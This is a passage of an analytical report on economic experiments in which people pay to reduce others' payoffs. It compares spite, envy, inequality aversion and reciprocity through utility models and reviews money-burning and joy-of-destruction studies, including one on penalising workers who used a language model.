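# Spite, envy and paying to reduce others' payoffs in economic experiments

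## Spite, envy and how an experiment can tell them apart

In many economic experiments, people give up some of their own money to reduce what a stranger receives, leaving both with less. Economists have studied this behaviour under several names, including "money burning" and "antisocial behaviour". *Destruction* is a more neutral word because it describes the act without assuming a motive, which is what most of the debate is about.

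In a simple example, one player has 10 and a stranger has 20. She can pay 1 to reduce his money by 4, which would leave her with 9 and him with 16. Nobody receives the money they lose. A player who cares only about her own money would not pay. So a player who pays must care about something else, but we can't tell what from the payment alone.

### What could make her pay

A player who pays to reduce a richer stranger's payoff may be spiteful. *Spite* is a willingness to bear a cost to lower another person's payoff, where the aim is the loss itself rather than some later gain from it. A spiteful player pays if her ill will is strong enough for the price, whether or not the stranger is richer than she is.

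*Envy* is pain at another's better fortune. In economic models it is a loss of utility from having less than someone else. An envious player pays because she has 10 and the other player has 20, and paying narrows the gap from 10 to 7. Psychologists distinguish malicious envy, which includes a wish to pull the other person down, from benign envy, which includes a wish to rise to that person's level. Only malicious envy gives her a reason to pay here. Some economists also use "envy" for the discomfort of having more than others. Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, objects that envy requires a sense of being in the inferior position, so what a better-off person feels about a poorer one is a different emotion, which might be pity or fear of being envied. That seems right, and this report uses the narrower sense from here on.

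*Inequality aversion* is a dislike of unequal payoffs in either direction, usually stronger when one has less. An inequality-averse player with 10 has the same reason as an envious one to pay to reduce the payoff of someone with 20. The two motives differ only when the player is ahead. In *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, Kerschbamer (2015) defines an envious person as someone who minds others having more but is indifferent to their having less, while an inequality-averse person minds both. Labels vary a good deal in this literature, and Kerschbamer points out that what one earlier author called envy is spite by Kerschbamer's definition.

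*Status* means one's standing in the eyes of others or one's rank among them, as distinct from one's absolute payoff. If rank just means who comes first, paying doesn't improve hers, because she is second at 10 against 20 and still second at 9 against 16. If she cares how far behind she is, paying helps, because it narrows the gap from 10 to 7. If she wants other people's regard, paying can help only if someone is watching.

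The remaining motives depend on what the stranger has done or might do. *Negative reciprocity* is the wish to hurt someone who has hurt you; *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* describes it as enjoying a cut in the payoff of someone you think has harmed you or wants to. This stranger has done nothing, so a reciprocal player keeps her money unless she somehow blames him for the 20. *Pre-emptive retaliation* is destroying someone's payoff because you expect others to destroy yours, and it can arise only if the stranger has the same power she has. Kerschbamer's definition of negative reciprocity covers expected as well as observed meanness, so it would include pre-emptive retaliation. Keeping the two separate is better because experimenters rule them out in different ways.

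### Two utility functions

The standard model of inequality aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. Write x for the player's own payoff and y for the other's. With two players, her utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The "max" term multiplied by α equals the gap between the players when she is behind, and the one multiplied by β equals the gap when she is ahead. Each is zero otherwise. So α measures how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α.

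If she keeps her money at 10 against 20, her utility is 10 − 10α. If she pays, it is 9 − 7α. Paying is better when 3α > 1, that is, when α > 1/3. More generally, paying c to remove k costs her c and narrows the gap by k − c, so a player who stays behind will do it when

α > c/(k − c)

Fehr and Schmidt express the same condition as an exchange rate. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if this lowers her opponent's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $4 when α is 1/3. They think some people have an α as high as 4, and these people would give up a dollar to lower the opponent's payoff by only $1.25.

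The proviso about staying behind matters because the condition changes if paying puts her ahead. If the stranger had held 12, paying would have changed the payoffs from 10 for her and 12 for the stranger to 9 and 8. Part of the reduction would then have put her ahead instead of closing the gap, so the condition becomes α > (1 + β)/2, which is harder to meet.

Pure spite needs a simpler function:

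U = x − σy

The weight σ is how much she dislikes each unit in the other player's hands. Keeping gives 10 − 20σ and paying gives 9 − 16σ, so she pays when σ > 1/4, and in general when

σ > c/k

Neither player's income appears in this condition. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used a similar linear function, with a positive weight on the other player's money for altruists and a negative one for spiteful people. A fixed weight did not fit behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. Levine therefore let the weight also depend on how kind or spiteful the other player seems to be. The fixed σ is a simplification, because a person's spite probably varies with its target.

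No amount of data on poorer players destroying richer players' money can, on its own, distinguish envy from spite. When a player is behind, the Fehr–Schmidt function is (1 + α)x − αy. Dividing it by 1 + α changes no choice and gives the spite function with σ = α/(1 + α). The thresholds α = 1/3 and σ = 1/4 are therefore equivalent. More generally, for every envious player there is a spiteful player who makes the same choices at every price, as long as both stay behind.

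### The same choice with equal incomes

If both players instead start with 10, paying 1 to remove 4 leaves her with 9 and him with 6. The inequality-averse player's utility is 10 if she keeps her money and 9 − 3β if she pays. Since β is never negative in the Fehr–Schmidt model, she never pays, however large her α. The purely envious player, whose β is zero, does not pay either. The spiteful player's utility is 10 − 10σ if she keeps her money and 9 − 6σ if she pays, so she pays when σ > 1/4, as before.

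The later designs rely on this test. In money-burning games, players have unequal incomes, so envy and inequality aversion can influence their choices. Joy-of-destruction games appear to rule out both motives by giving players equal endowments.

The test has a gap because Fehr and Schmidt's assumption about β rules out people who like being ahead. They say they believe others like this exist, but leave them out because such people have practically no effect on the equilibrium in the experiments the model was meant to explain. That is a fair reason in a paper about bargaining and markets, but a poor one when the subject is hostility. A player with β below −1/3 pays to reduce the other player's income when both have 10, because she enjoys the resulting lead. If β equals −α, the Fehr–Schmidt function becomes the spite function at every income. In a two-player choice over money, wanting the largest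 possible lead and disliking the other player's money are the same preference. Kerschbamer therefore puts spiteful, competitive and status-seeking people in one class.

Concern for rank alone is easier to detect. A player who only wants to come first has no reason to pay when she has 10 and the other player has 20, because paying would not put her ahead. She does have a reason when both have 10, since paying turns the tie into a win. When she has 20 and the other player has 10, she has already won and has no reason to pay, but a spiteful player would still pay.

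| Motive | 10 against 20 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Envy or inequality aversion | pays if α > 1/3 | keeps | keeps |
| Spite, or a wish for the largest lead | pays if σ > 1/4 | pays if σ > 1/4 | pays if σ > 1/4 |
| Wish to come first | keeps | pays if winning is worth more than 1 | keeps |
| Negative reciprocity | pays only if she feels wronged | pays only if she feels wronged | pays only if she feels wronged |

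Kerschbamer turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. The subject chooses several times between an equal split and an unequal one, which gives the other person sometimes more than the subject and sometimes less. Kerschbamer calls a person spiteful only if she is hostile both to people who have more than she does and to people who have less, because somebody who reduces the other person's payoff when both have 10 might, in principle, be hostile only to people who have less. The procedure assumes that a person's attitude can change only at equality, and Krawczyk and Le Lec, in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, found that a closely related assumption generally holds.

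Fewer than 7% of Kerschbamer's own subjects made choices consistent with spite. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, sorted people into three main types (inequality-averse, altruistic and mostly selfish), none of them spiteful. Spite as a stable attitude towards strangers therefore seems uncommon. If a game produces much more destruction than these results would suggest, its design may have given subjects other reasons to destroy.

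### What an experimenter has to remove

Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review the joy-of-destruction experiments and list the ordinary motives that the game is meant to exclude. Material gain is the easiest to exclude, because the money vanishes instead of passing to the destroyer, and there is no contest that she would be more likely to win if her rival lost income.

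An experiment can rule out punishment as a motive if the other player has done nothing anyone could want to punish. Häger, Oud and Schunk (2012) did this with schoolchildren in *Egalitarian Envy*. One child chose between 6 sweets for herself with 8 for an anonymous classmate, and 5 for herself with 3 for the classmate. The classmate made no decisions, so the child had no unkindness to repay or fear. The gap is two sweets either way, so a child who minds being ahead as much as being behind has no reason to give up the sixth sweet. Häger and colleagues call the 5-and-3 choice envious, but the design can't separate envy from spite (a σ above 1/5 is enough) or from a wish to come first, because either would lead a child to make the same choice.

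Fear that the other player will destroy is harder to rule out, and it means that equal endowments rule out inequality aversion only for a player who expects payoffs to stay equal. Suppose both players hold 10, each can pay 1 to remove 4 from the other, and they decide simultaneously. If one player is sure the other will destroy, she expects to finish with 6 against his 9, or 5 against 5 if she destroys too. She therefore pays if she is inequality-averse with α > 1/3. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will destroy, she pays when α exceeds β by more than 2/3.

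She may also want to retaliate in advance for the destruction she expects from him, which is pre-emptive retaliation in the strict sense. This does not protect her, because they decide at the same time and her choice cannot affect his. Destruction is self-defence only in games where it disables the opponent. Experimenters can avoid all of these problems by using a *unilateral game*, in which only one player can destroy and the other has no move.

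The remaining factor is reputation. Most experimenters who use the joy-of-destruction game to measure hostility have people play it only once. In repeated play a victim can retaliate in a later round, which Jeon and Mago note can either set off an escalation or deter the first act of destruction. Anonymity prevents others from rewarding or shunning the destroyer afterwards. It also removes status in the eyes of others, but a player who can see both amounts can still compare them and privately enjoy being ahead. Jeon and Mago's claim that anonymity prevents social comparison and status seeking is therefore too strong.

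The stakes also have to be real, since a person who destroys imaginary money gives up nothing, though in practice this seems to make little difference. Jeon and Mago cite a comparison in which real money slightly reduced destruction and people's responses to price and inequality changed little.

### The price of destruction

The *price of destruction* is what the destroyer pays for each unit of money she removes from the other player, c/k in the notation above. In the running example it is 1/4. A spiteful player destroys if her σ is above the price. An envious player who stays behind destroys if her α is above the price divided by one minus the price, which rises faster than the price itself. At a price of 1/2, she needs an α above 1. At a price of 1, she never destroys, because both payoffs fall by the same amount and the gap does not change. A spiteful player would destroy at that price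 only if her σ were above 1, and Levine's model excludes weights that large.

A price of zero creates the opposite problem, because even slight ill will or carelessness is enough to make someone reduce another person's payoff. Boredom may well play a part too. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago review, giving people something else to do significantly reduced destruction. A positive price screens out people who do not much mind either way. Häger and colleagues made the choice in their experiment costly partly to lower the chance of attributing a decision to envy when it had another cause.

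A positive price measures how strong a motive is, but it cannot distinguish spite from the other motives that remain. Jeon and Mago come close to claiming that it can, since they take the persistence of destruction when people have to pay for it as a sign of intrinsic motives such as spite or malice. But envious and angry players also pay. To identify the motive, an experiment has to vary the incomes, the information and the other player's powers.

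### Jeon and Mago's framework

Jeon and Mago also offer a single utility function with room for most of these motives. It is a sum of five parts. One is the money the player has left after paying for any destruction and suffering any herself. Another is her feeling about how the two payoffs compare, and a function like Fehr and Schmidt's fits in there. Then comes a fixed satisfaction from the act of destroying, however much or little it removes, and separately a satisfaction that grows with the amount removed. The last part is reciprocity: destroying becomes more attractive if she thinks the other player has destroyed her money or is about to. (They use the letters α and β for the act and the damage, which have nothing to do with Fehr and Schmidt's α and β.)

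When both players have 10 in a unilateral game, reciprocity plays no part, and for an inequality-averse player the comparison of payoffs can only count against destroying. For that player to destroy, any satisfaction from the act and from the damage must together exceed the price. Somebody who gets satisfaction worth 1.1 from the act alone will pay 1 to remove 4, and would also pay 1 to remove a few cents. Somebody who cares about the damage would not pay 1 to remove so little. Spite, as defined above, is about the damage, while satisfaction from the act might just be pleasure in having an effect on something.

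An experimenter could separate satisfaction from the act of destruction from satisfaction from the damage by holding the cost fixed and varying the amount removed. A yes-or-no decision at one price cannot separate them, and a free decision is even less informative, because any positive amount of either satisfaction is enough to make someone destroy. Jeon and Mago read the original joy-of-destruction experiment, in which destruction was free, as a case where satisfaction from the act dominated. Their own function does not require that reading, since a slight taste for the damage would have produced the same choices.

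## Money-burning games between players with unequal incomes

Zizzo and Oswald (2001) introduced the money-burning game with unequal incomes in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* Most of their subjects paid to reduce other players' money, and the amount they destroyed surprised the two economists. Their subjects' motives are less clear. The players who lost most were the richest in their groups, but they were also the ones who had received money for no good reason. And since all players could destroy each other's money, some may have done so because they expected to lose their own.

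### How the game worked

Zizzo and Oswald ran the experiment at Warwick University in July 1998 with 116 people, most of them students, in anonymous groups of four. After some practice, each group played ten rounds of betting. In every round, two players received 100 doblons (an experimental currency worth 0.6 pence each) and the other two received 130. Players could bet any amount of this, with one chance in three of gaining twice their stake and two chances in three of losing it, so bets broke even on average. Everyone could see the other players' running totals.

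The two players with 130 doblons got them because their surnames came first alphabetically. After the last bet, they also received a gift of 500 doblons each, which the computer announced to the whole group. Together, these advantages were worth 800 doblons, or £4.80, per player. The advantaged players entered the final stage with about £11 on average, and the disadvantaged players with about £6.

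In the final stage, each player could enter how many doblons to "eliminate" from each of the others. The instructions avoided the word "burn". The price of destruction was 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25, depending on the session. Players could try out choices and see the results on screen before committing. They all decided once, at the same time, and the computer then carried out everyone's choices.

### How much players destroyed, and at what price

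In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, about 62% of players paid to destroy someone's money, and the average player lost 48.7% of her earnings. Misunderstanding explains little of this. Leaving out ten people whose questionnaire answers showed confusion hardly changed the share who destroyed money. In about half the sessions, the researchers also explained the rules aloud. Among players who understood the game, a smaller share destroyed money in these sessions than in the others (58% against 67%), but more money was destroyed.

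The share of players who destroyed something had no clear relation to the price, although the experimenters had expected a price of 0.25 per doblon destroyed to deter most people. The amount destroyed fell from about 940 doblons per player at the three lower prices to about 525 at 0.25. Players at the highest price still spent the most on destruction, almost 15% of their own earnings, because each doblon cost more to destroy.

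This is a problem for the theory of envy. The Fehr–Schmidt function extends to groups by averaging a player's gaps with each of the others. Suppose the poorest of four players considers destroying one doblon of a richer player's money at price p. This costs her p and narrows her gap with that player by 1 − p. But she is now p poorer, so she falls further behind the other two players as well. Her three gaps shrink by 1 − 3p in total, and she pays only if

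α > 3p/(1 − 3p)

At a price of 0.02, the poorest player will burn money if her α is above about 0.06, a very slight dislike of being behind. At 0.25 she needs an α above 3, near the top of the range Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible. If this kind of envy drove the poorest players, many fewer of them should have burned money at the higher prices. Spite doesn't easily explain the lack of a clear fall either, because a spiteful player needs a σ above p, which also rises more than tenfold. But with only seven or eight groups at each price, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in the share who burned.

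### Whose money they destroyed

Zizzo and Oswald call a player *rank egalitarian* if, for any two other players, she destroys at least as much of the richer one's money as of the poorer one's. The term refers to the other players' ranks and does not mean that she wants a higher rank for herself. Among players who destroyed money, 81% of the poorer two in each group and 71% of the richer two were rank egalitarian.

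Some players would have destroyed more of the rich players' money by chance, because a rich player has more to lose. To check for this, Zizzo and Oswald simulated players who destroyed random fractions of everyone's money. The correlation between a victim's rank in wealth and her rank in losses averaged 0.16 in the simulations, compared with 0.58 in the experiment. Players evidently cared how money was divided among the others, which contradicts a model by Bolton and Ockenfels in which people care only about their own payoff and their own share of the total.

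Players may have targeted the rich because they were rich or because they had not deserved their money. Zizzo and Oswald concede that their experiment cannot cleanly separate the two explanations, since almost everyone who was rich had received the gifts. They estimate that disadvantaged players destroyed 1.02 doblons for each doblon of a victim's unearned advantage and 0.65 for each doblon of the victim's other money. For advantaged players the order was reversed, at 0.42 and 0.82. Standard models of envy and inequality aversion predict equal figures for both kinds of money, because in these models a gap of a given size hurts just as much whatever its source.

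The margins of error are wide, so these estimates alone are weak evidence. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) pooled the data with those of a follow-up experiment. In the pooled data, disadvantaged players treated the two kinds of money differently, but the difference among advantaged players could be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence that desert mattered to the players who missed out on the gifts. For the players who received them, the data show only that they did not single out gifts for destruction.

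### Whether players were afraid

In the original data, advantaged players, who had received unearned gifts, destroyed money about as often and as much as disadvantaged ones, although Jeon and Mago write that undeservedly disadvantaged players were more likely to destroy. Resentment of unearned gifts does not explain why the recipients destroyed money too. Envy cannot explain all of the destruction either, because the richest player in a group has nobody richer to envy.

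One player who had received a gift and won the most doblons expected the others to attack, and wrote on the questionnaire, "So I fried them first". Zizzo and Oswald suspect that such pre-emptive retaliation was common among advantaged players. About 15% of the advantaged players who destroyed money took at least as much from the disadvantaged as from the other advantaged player. None of the disadvantaged players did this.

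Expectations could also have affected how much money players destroyed. A player who expected others to destroy the rich players' money could save her own, which would have reduced destruction. But the experimenters could not ask anyone to pay them, so they raised negative balances to zero. Anyone who expected to lose everything could therefore destroy other people's money for free. About a quarter of the 1998 players went bankrupt. Zizzo and Oswald point out that bankruptcy was equally common among those who destroyed money and those who did not. But the incentive depended on whether players expected to go bankrupt, which this comparison does not measure.

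Zizzo (2003), in *Money burning and rank egalitarianism with random dictators*, removed these complications by carrying out only one player's choices. All four players made their choices, and the computer then drew one player at random whose choices took effect. Because nobody else's choices counted when hers did, a player could not have her money burned in the same draw in which she burned others' money, and she had no reason to think about what the others would do.

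Almost half the players still destroyed money. Zizzo's longer 2000 paper, which appears to describe the same experiment, with 72 subjects in Oxford, puts the share at 47.9%. Advantaged and disadvantaged players were about equally likely to do it (47% and 49%). Fear is therefore not necessary for destruction in this game, even among players who start ahead. Some advantaged players still had less than the other advantaged player, and others may have cared about the gaps between the people they were deciding for. The 2003 paper counts about three-quarters of those who destroyed money as rank egalitarian, and the 2000 paper counts 82%.

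The fall from 62% to 48% is weak evidence that fear increased the destruction of money in the original game. Zizzo had also improved the instructions, so he ran five extra groups of the original game with the new instructions, all at a price of 0.25. Neither the share of players who destroyed money nor the amount they destroyed differed significantly between the two games at that price, but with so few groups, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

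The longer paper also gives only weak support to Jeon and Mago's finding that players became more sensitive to price in the random-dictator game. The correlation between price and the amount destroyed was −0.17 in that game and −0.16 in the original one, and the correlation between price and the decision to destroy was the same in both. Only the advantaged players responded noticeably more to price once fear was removed, which would make sense if fear had previously made them destroy money whatever it cost.

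### Random incomes and the option to give

Players whose only option is to destroy income may do so because they think the experimenter wants them to. Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007), in *Egalitarian motives in humans*, therefore let players give as well. They put 120 students at the University of California, Davis, in new groups of four for each of five rounds. A computer gave every player a random income. After seeing all four incomes, a player could pay 1 to lower another player's income by 3, or pay 1 to raise it by 3. Players never met the same person twice, and how much income others destroyed of theirs in one round did not affect how much they destroyed in the next.

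Over the five rounds, 68% of players reduced someone's income at least once and 74% raised someone's. Players aimed 71% of their reductions at people with above-average incomes in their group and 62% of their gifts at people with below-average incomes. The player with the lowest income in a group spent 96% more on reductions than the player with the highest. Nobody in this game had earned their income or received it as a special favour, so players who reduced the highest incomes were reacting to the inequality itself or to the luck behind it.

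The gifts suggest that many of these players wanted more equality. Someone motivated only by envy or spite would have no reason to give money to a person poorer than herself. Dawes and colleagues also asked players to imagine meeting a group member with a much higher income, and 75% said they would be at least somewhat annoyed. Players who reported annoyance or anger spent 26% more than the rest on reducing high incomes and 70% more on raising low ones. In a similar game, Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) found that people with a stronger preference for equality were also more willing to punish those who contributed little to a common fund.

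Dawes and colleagues take their results as support for the Fehr–Schmidt model over rivals that do not predict whose income people will change. However, the model's basic version does not describe well who gave and who destroyed. At the experiment's price of 1/3, a lowest earner who pays 1 to take 3 from a richer player narrows that gap by 2 but widens her gaps with the other two players by 1 each. Her total disadvantage stays the same and she is 1 poorer, so under the model she should never pay, however envious she is. Zizzo makes the same point about high prices in groups of four. Yet the lowest earners in Dawes and colleagues' experiment spent far more on destruction than the highest earners. Perhaps they compared themselves mainly with the top earner, or minded one very large gap more than several moderate ones.

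There may also be so many gifts and reductions in the same game because some people simply enjoy changing other people's results, in either direction. Jeon and Mago discuss this possibility, which could explain why some people are both generous and destructive. It does not explain why most reductions targeted high earners and most gifts went to low earners.

### Earned, lucky and unfair incomes

If desert matters, people should destroy less when others have earned their advantage. *Inequality and Procedural Fairness in a Money-Burning and Stealing Experiment* (Zizzo, 2004) compared arbitrary gifts with a fairer procedure. An earlier paper by Zizzo describes what seems to be the same experiment, with 127 subjects. In some sessions the extra money was given out by alphabetical order, and in others it went as prizes to the two players who had done best in the betting. A player could then pay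 a flat fee of 10% of her own money to destroy other people's money or move it between players. In about half the sessions she could also take it for herself.

Disadvantaged players targeted gifts that had been assigned alphabetically and largely ignored the victims' other money. They did not single out prizes won in a fair lottery, so even a weak claim to the money seems to have discouraged players from destroying it.

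Players also redistributed, destroyed and stole more overall in the sessions with arbitrary gifts. But much of the increase came from the recipients, who stole more than the prize-winners did. Zizzo suggests that they expected others to attack them and were defending themselves. Unfairness may therefore make the people it favours more hostile, for reasons that have little to do with what anyone deserves.

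Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, ran a cleaner comparison and got the opposite result. Players were in pairs, and only the poorer one could act, so she had no reason to fear that the richer one would destroy her money. She could reduce the richer player's money in ten steps, each costing 2.5% of her own endowment, and taking all ten made the two equal. For example, a player with €4 facing one with €20 could pay €1 to leave both with €3. The computer set the endowments at random in one version, while in the other they depended on how often each player could click a mouse in one minute.

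When incomes were random, 32% of players destroyed some money, compared with 39% when incomes depended on effort, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who destroyed money took an average of 6.4 of the ten steps in the effort version and 3.3 in the random version. Celse had predicted less destruction in the effort version. He attributes the result to people feeling envy or resentment more strongly after working hard for a poor result.

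The effort version may have been less fair than it looks. Celse needed the acting player to always be the poorer one, so he gave the two roles different pay. The acting player could earn €4 or €16, while the passive player could earn €8, €20 or €32. Chance decided who got which role, and even a very fast clicker in the acting role could not earn more than €16. If players knew or guessed this, they were reacting to an unfair pay scale as well as to a difference in effort. Still, the experiment shows that having people work for unequal incomes is not enough to make poorer players accept the inequality.

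In a 2018 experiment by Dietmar Fehr, which Celse summarises, people did a task for pay that depended partly on how they compared with others, and they could cheat to improve their score. They destroyed more money when the inequality came from immoral behaviour. This fits the idea that people care whether inequality is deserved, although Celse notes that the design did not carefully separate inequality due to effort from inequality due to luck.

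Grosch and Rau (2020) studied how the procedure for deciding who gets paid affects money burning. In Jeon and Mago's account, people first completed work tasks, and those who earned nothing could then destroy the money of someone who had been paid. Non-earners destroyed significantly more when a discriminatory rule had disregarded their performance than when pay depended on performance or was arbitrary. Under the discriminatory rule, almost all of them destroyed a lot, whatever their general attitude to inequality and whether or not they thought the earner deserved the money. Under the other two procedures, people's dislike of inequality helped to explain how much they destroyed. The earners had not chosen the discriminatory rule, so the non-earners were punishing people who had done them no wrong.

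In an experiment by Gangadharan and colleagues (2021), also summarised by Jeon and Mago, players started as high or low earners, and some could move up. The chance to move up reduced destruction, especially by low earners, and reduced it more when moving up depended on effort than when it depended on luck. Low earners who can still rise have another way to close the gap, and they may also find the system less unfair. Either or both could explain the fall in destruction.

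### Destroying the earnings of people who used a language model

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) kept the victims' earnings constant and varied how they had earned them. They paid workers £0.20 per correct answer to count small pictures in five grids, and some workers could press a button to see a correct answer that Google's Gemini model had produced in advance. A second group, 491 people from a representative British sample, then decided how much of various workers' bonuses to destroy. Each person in this group had 40 pence to spend, and each penny spent removed 5 pence from a worker's bonus.

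Every worker the deciders judged had all five answers right and had earned the same £1 bonus. On average, deciders destroyed about 10% of the bonus if the worker had no access to the model and 36% if the worker had used it on all five tasks. The average share destroyed rose with each additional use. Inequality aversion based on payoffs alone cannot explain this, because the payoffs were the same in every case. Deciders seem to have objected to the shortcut, even though it had cost them nothing. They were also more hostile to heavier users whom they rated as lazier and less competent.

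When deciders had only a worker's own report of how much she had used the model, they destroyed 11.5% of the bonus if she reported no use, slightly more than the 9.7% they destroyed when they knew for certain that she hadn't used it. The difference reversed for heavy use. Workers who reported using the model on every task lost 32%, compared with 36% when deciders knew this for certain. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that deciders suspected workers of lying when they reported no use.

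The 36% figure probably overstates how much people would destroy outside this setting. Each decider judged 13 workers who differed mainly in how much they used the model, which strongly suggests to the decider that use ought to matter. The results were similar in each person's first block of decisions alone, but a block on model users still showed six levels of use in a row. Deciders also varied a good deal, and even for full use the median decider destroyed 20% of the bonus.

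### How much of this could be spite

Money-burning games can show that people will pay to reduce advantages they regard as undeserved. They are much less useful for detecting spite, because when a poorer player destroys a richer player's money, spite looks the same as envy. In Celse's game, the player who could destroy money was always the poorer one.

Even rank egalitarianism does not rule out spite. A player who destroys all the money of everyone in her group takes the most from the richest, who has the most to lose, and so she counts as rank egalitarian. Zizzo's game with a flat fee is a better test for spite. Once a player had paid the fee, she could destroy more money for free, so a player who wished everyone ill had no reason to stop before the others had nothing left. In the sessions without stealing, only 2 of the 32 players who took some action went that far. The other 30 may have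 felt some ill will towards particular people, but they did not simply want others to have as little as possible.

A few choices look more like spite. In the game run by Dawes and colleagues, players with below-average incomes reduced the income of another below-average player 12.2% of the time, which the researchers say egalitarian motives cannot explain. But some of these victims would have been richer than the player who attacked them, so envy remains a possible motive.

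Deciders destroyed 10% of the bonus on average when a worker had no access to a language model, which is similarly hard to interpret. These workers had harmed nobody, and the median decider left their bonus alone. Envy could have played a part if deciders compared the worker's £1 bonus with the 40 pence they themselves could spend or keep, but not if they compared total pay, which was £2.65 for the decider and £2.00 for the worker.

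## Joy-of-destruction games between players with equal incomes

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, introduced the joy-of-destruction game to test whether people would destroy a stranger's money when there was no income gap to close. In one version, almost 40% of decisions involved destruction, which Abbink and Sadrieh attributed to an emotional pleasure in being nasty. Later experimenters usually found that only a few people destroy a harmless stranger's money. Far more people destroy when they expect the stranger to destroy their money.

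### Destruction with and without cover

Abbink and Sadrieh recruited 40 undergraduates at Tilburg University and paired them anonymously for the whole session. In each round, each student received a random number of questionnaires about magazine advertisements, from one to three, and earned a fixed amount for each one they filled in. Partners therefore had equal incomes on average, but often not in a given round. Each student then wrote down how much of the partner's income to destroy, from nothing to 80 cents in steps of 10, at no cost to themselves.

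Nobody could profit from destruction, neither partner had received an unearned gift, and in the first round neither had done anything to deserve punishment. The questionnaires also took up most of the session, which made it less obvious that the experimenters were studying destruction.

In the open treatment, students learned exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden treatment, each student also lost a random amount between nothing and €1.60, and learned only the total loss. A student who lost 90 cents could not tell whether her partner had destroyed 80 cents of it or none, but one who lost more than €1.60 could tell that her partner had destroyed some of it. To make up for the random losses, Abbink and Sadrieh raised the pay per questionnaire from 80 cents to €1.20 in the hidden treatment, which kept the expected income at €1.60 a round in both treatments.

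Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open treatment and 39.4% in the hidden one. Open destruction led to immediate retaliation and soon faded. Hidden destruction showed no downward trend and came to about a fifth of the maximum over the session. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that students in the open treatment held back out of fear of retaliation rather than out of kindness. Destruction jumped in the last round, when nobody could retaliate, which supports this conclusion.

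Destruction also jumped in the last round of the hidden treatment. In the abstract of the 2009 journal version, Abbink and Sadrieh describe this as a treatment "without fear of retaliation". If students had felt no such fear at all, they should have destroyed about as much in the last round as in the others. Some probably worried that their choices were not hidden well enough.

Abbink and Sadrieh also say that their results refute an explanation based on expected inequality. A student with only one questionnaire had a two-in-three chance of being poorer than her partner, so an envious student should have destroyed most in that position. In the hidden treatment, students with one questionnaire destroyed 14 cents on average, compared with 22 cents for those with two and 13 cents for those with three. None of these differences was significant. But with only 20 pairs in the whole experiment,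 a fairly large effect of envy could have gone undetected, so "refute" is too strong.

### One round, at a price

In a repeated game, random losses protect the destroyer from retaliation and may also make her feel less guilty. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Herrmann ruled out retaliation by having people play only once. Both players had the same amount of money and could pay to reduce the other's. In the hidden treatment, there was some chance that the other player would lose the money anyway.

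Jeon and Mago report that each unit a player spent removed five from the other player, and that 10% of players paid to do this in the open treatment and 25.8% in the hidden one. Victims could not retaliate in either treatment. Abbink and Herrmann explain the difference by arguing that concealment lowers the moral cost of being nasty.

This is evidence about what holds people back, and only indirectly about what they want. The cover of chance makes destruction less worthwhile for a player who cares only about payoffs. Suppose chance would destroy the money anyway one time in three. Paying 1 then makes a difference only two times in three, so the expected damage falls from 5 to 3.3 and the effective price rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A purely spiteful player now needs a σ above 0.3, so fewer people should pay. More people paid here, so the cover must have eased some scruple or embarrassment.

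The effect of hiding destruction did not replicate in a larger experiment. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, ran open and hidden treatments with 300 Czech and Slovak students. They had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's, but found no significant difference between the treatments. Only 8.6% of the students destroyed anything, even though destruction was free.

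### Expecting to be a victim

Abbink and Sadrieh suggested pre-emptive retaliation as another explanation. Abbink and Herrmann asked their players what they expected. According to Jeon and Mago, among the players who destroyed money, 56.3% in the hidden treatment and 85.7% in the open treatment expected to lose their own. These percentages may be based on few people, perhaps as few as 9 out of 16 and 6 out of 7.

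Expectations like these do not prove that fear caused the destruction. A player who enjoys destroying a stranger's money may assume that others do too, or may want an excuse for doing it. But expecting a loss could be enough on its own to cause destruction, since it gives even an inequality-averse player a reason to destroy.

Staněk and colleagues' game makes a simple example. Each player has 60 Czech crowns (about €2.30) and can destroy 30 of the other's for free. Using the Fehr–Schmidt function, an inequality-averse player values the four possible outcomes like this:

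| | He keeps | He destroys |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps** | 60 | 30 − 30α |
| **She destroys** | 60 − 30β | 30 |

If the first player leaves the second player's money alone, she does best to leave his alone. If he destroys some of hers, she does better to destroy some of his too, because she will have 30 crowns either way and would rather he had 30 than 60. Economists call this a coordination game because each player wants to do what the other does.

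Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks he is to destroy. With an α of 1 and a β of 1/4, she destroys if she puts the chance above one in five. If destroying 30 crowns cost her 6, the price in Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, she would do it only if she put the chance above two in five. Two players like this can easily end up destroying each other's money because each fears that the other will destroy.

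The random losses in a hidden treatment can give an inequality-averse player a reason to destroy her partner's income, even if they start with equal incomes and she fully trusts her partner not to destroy hers. In Staněk and colleagues' hidden treatment, each player had a one-in-three chance of ending up with 30 crowns whatever the partner did. If the two players' luck is independent, an inequality-averse player who can destroy for free will do so whenever her aversion to being behind (α) is more than twice her aversion to being ahead (β), because destroying guarantees that she will not be the only one to lose.

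### Separating spite from retaliation

Negative reciprocity can also lead a player to do what she expects her partner to do. Staněk and colleagues separated this motive from inequality aversion and spite by giving the same students two more decisions.

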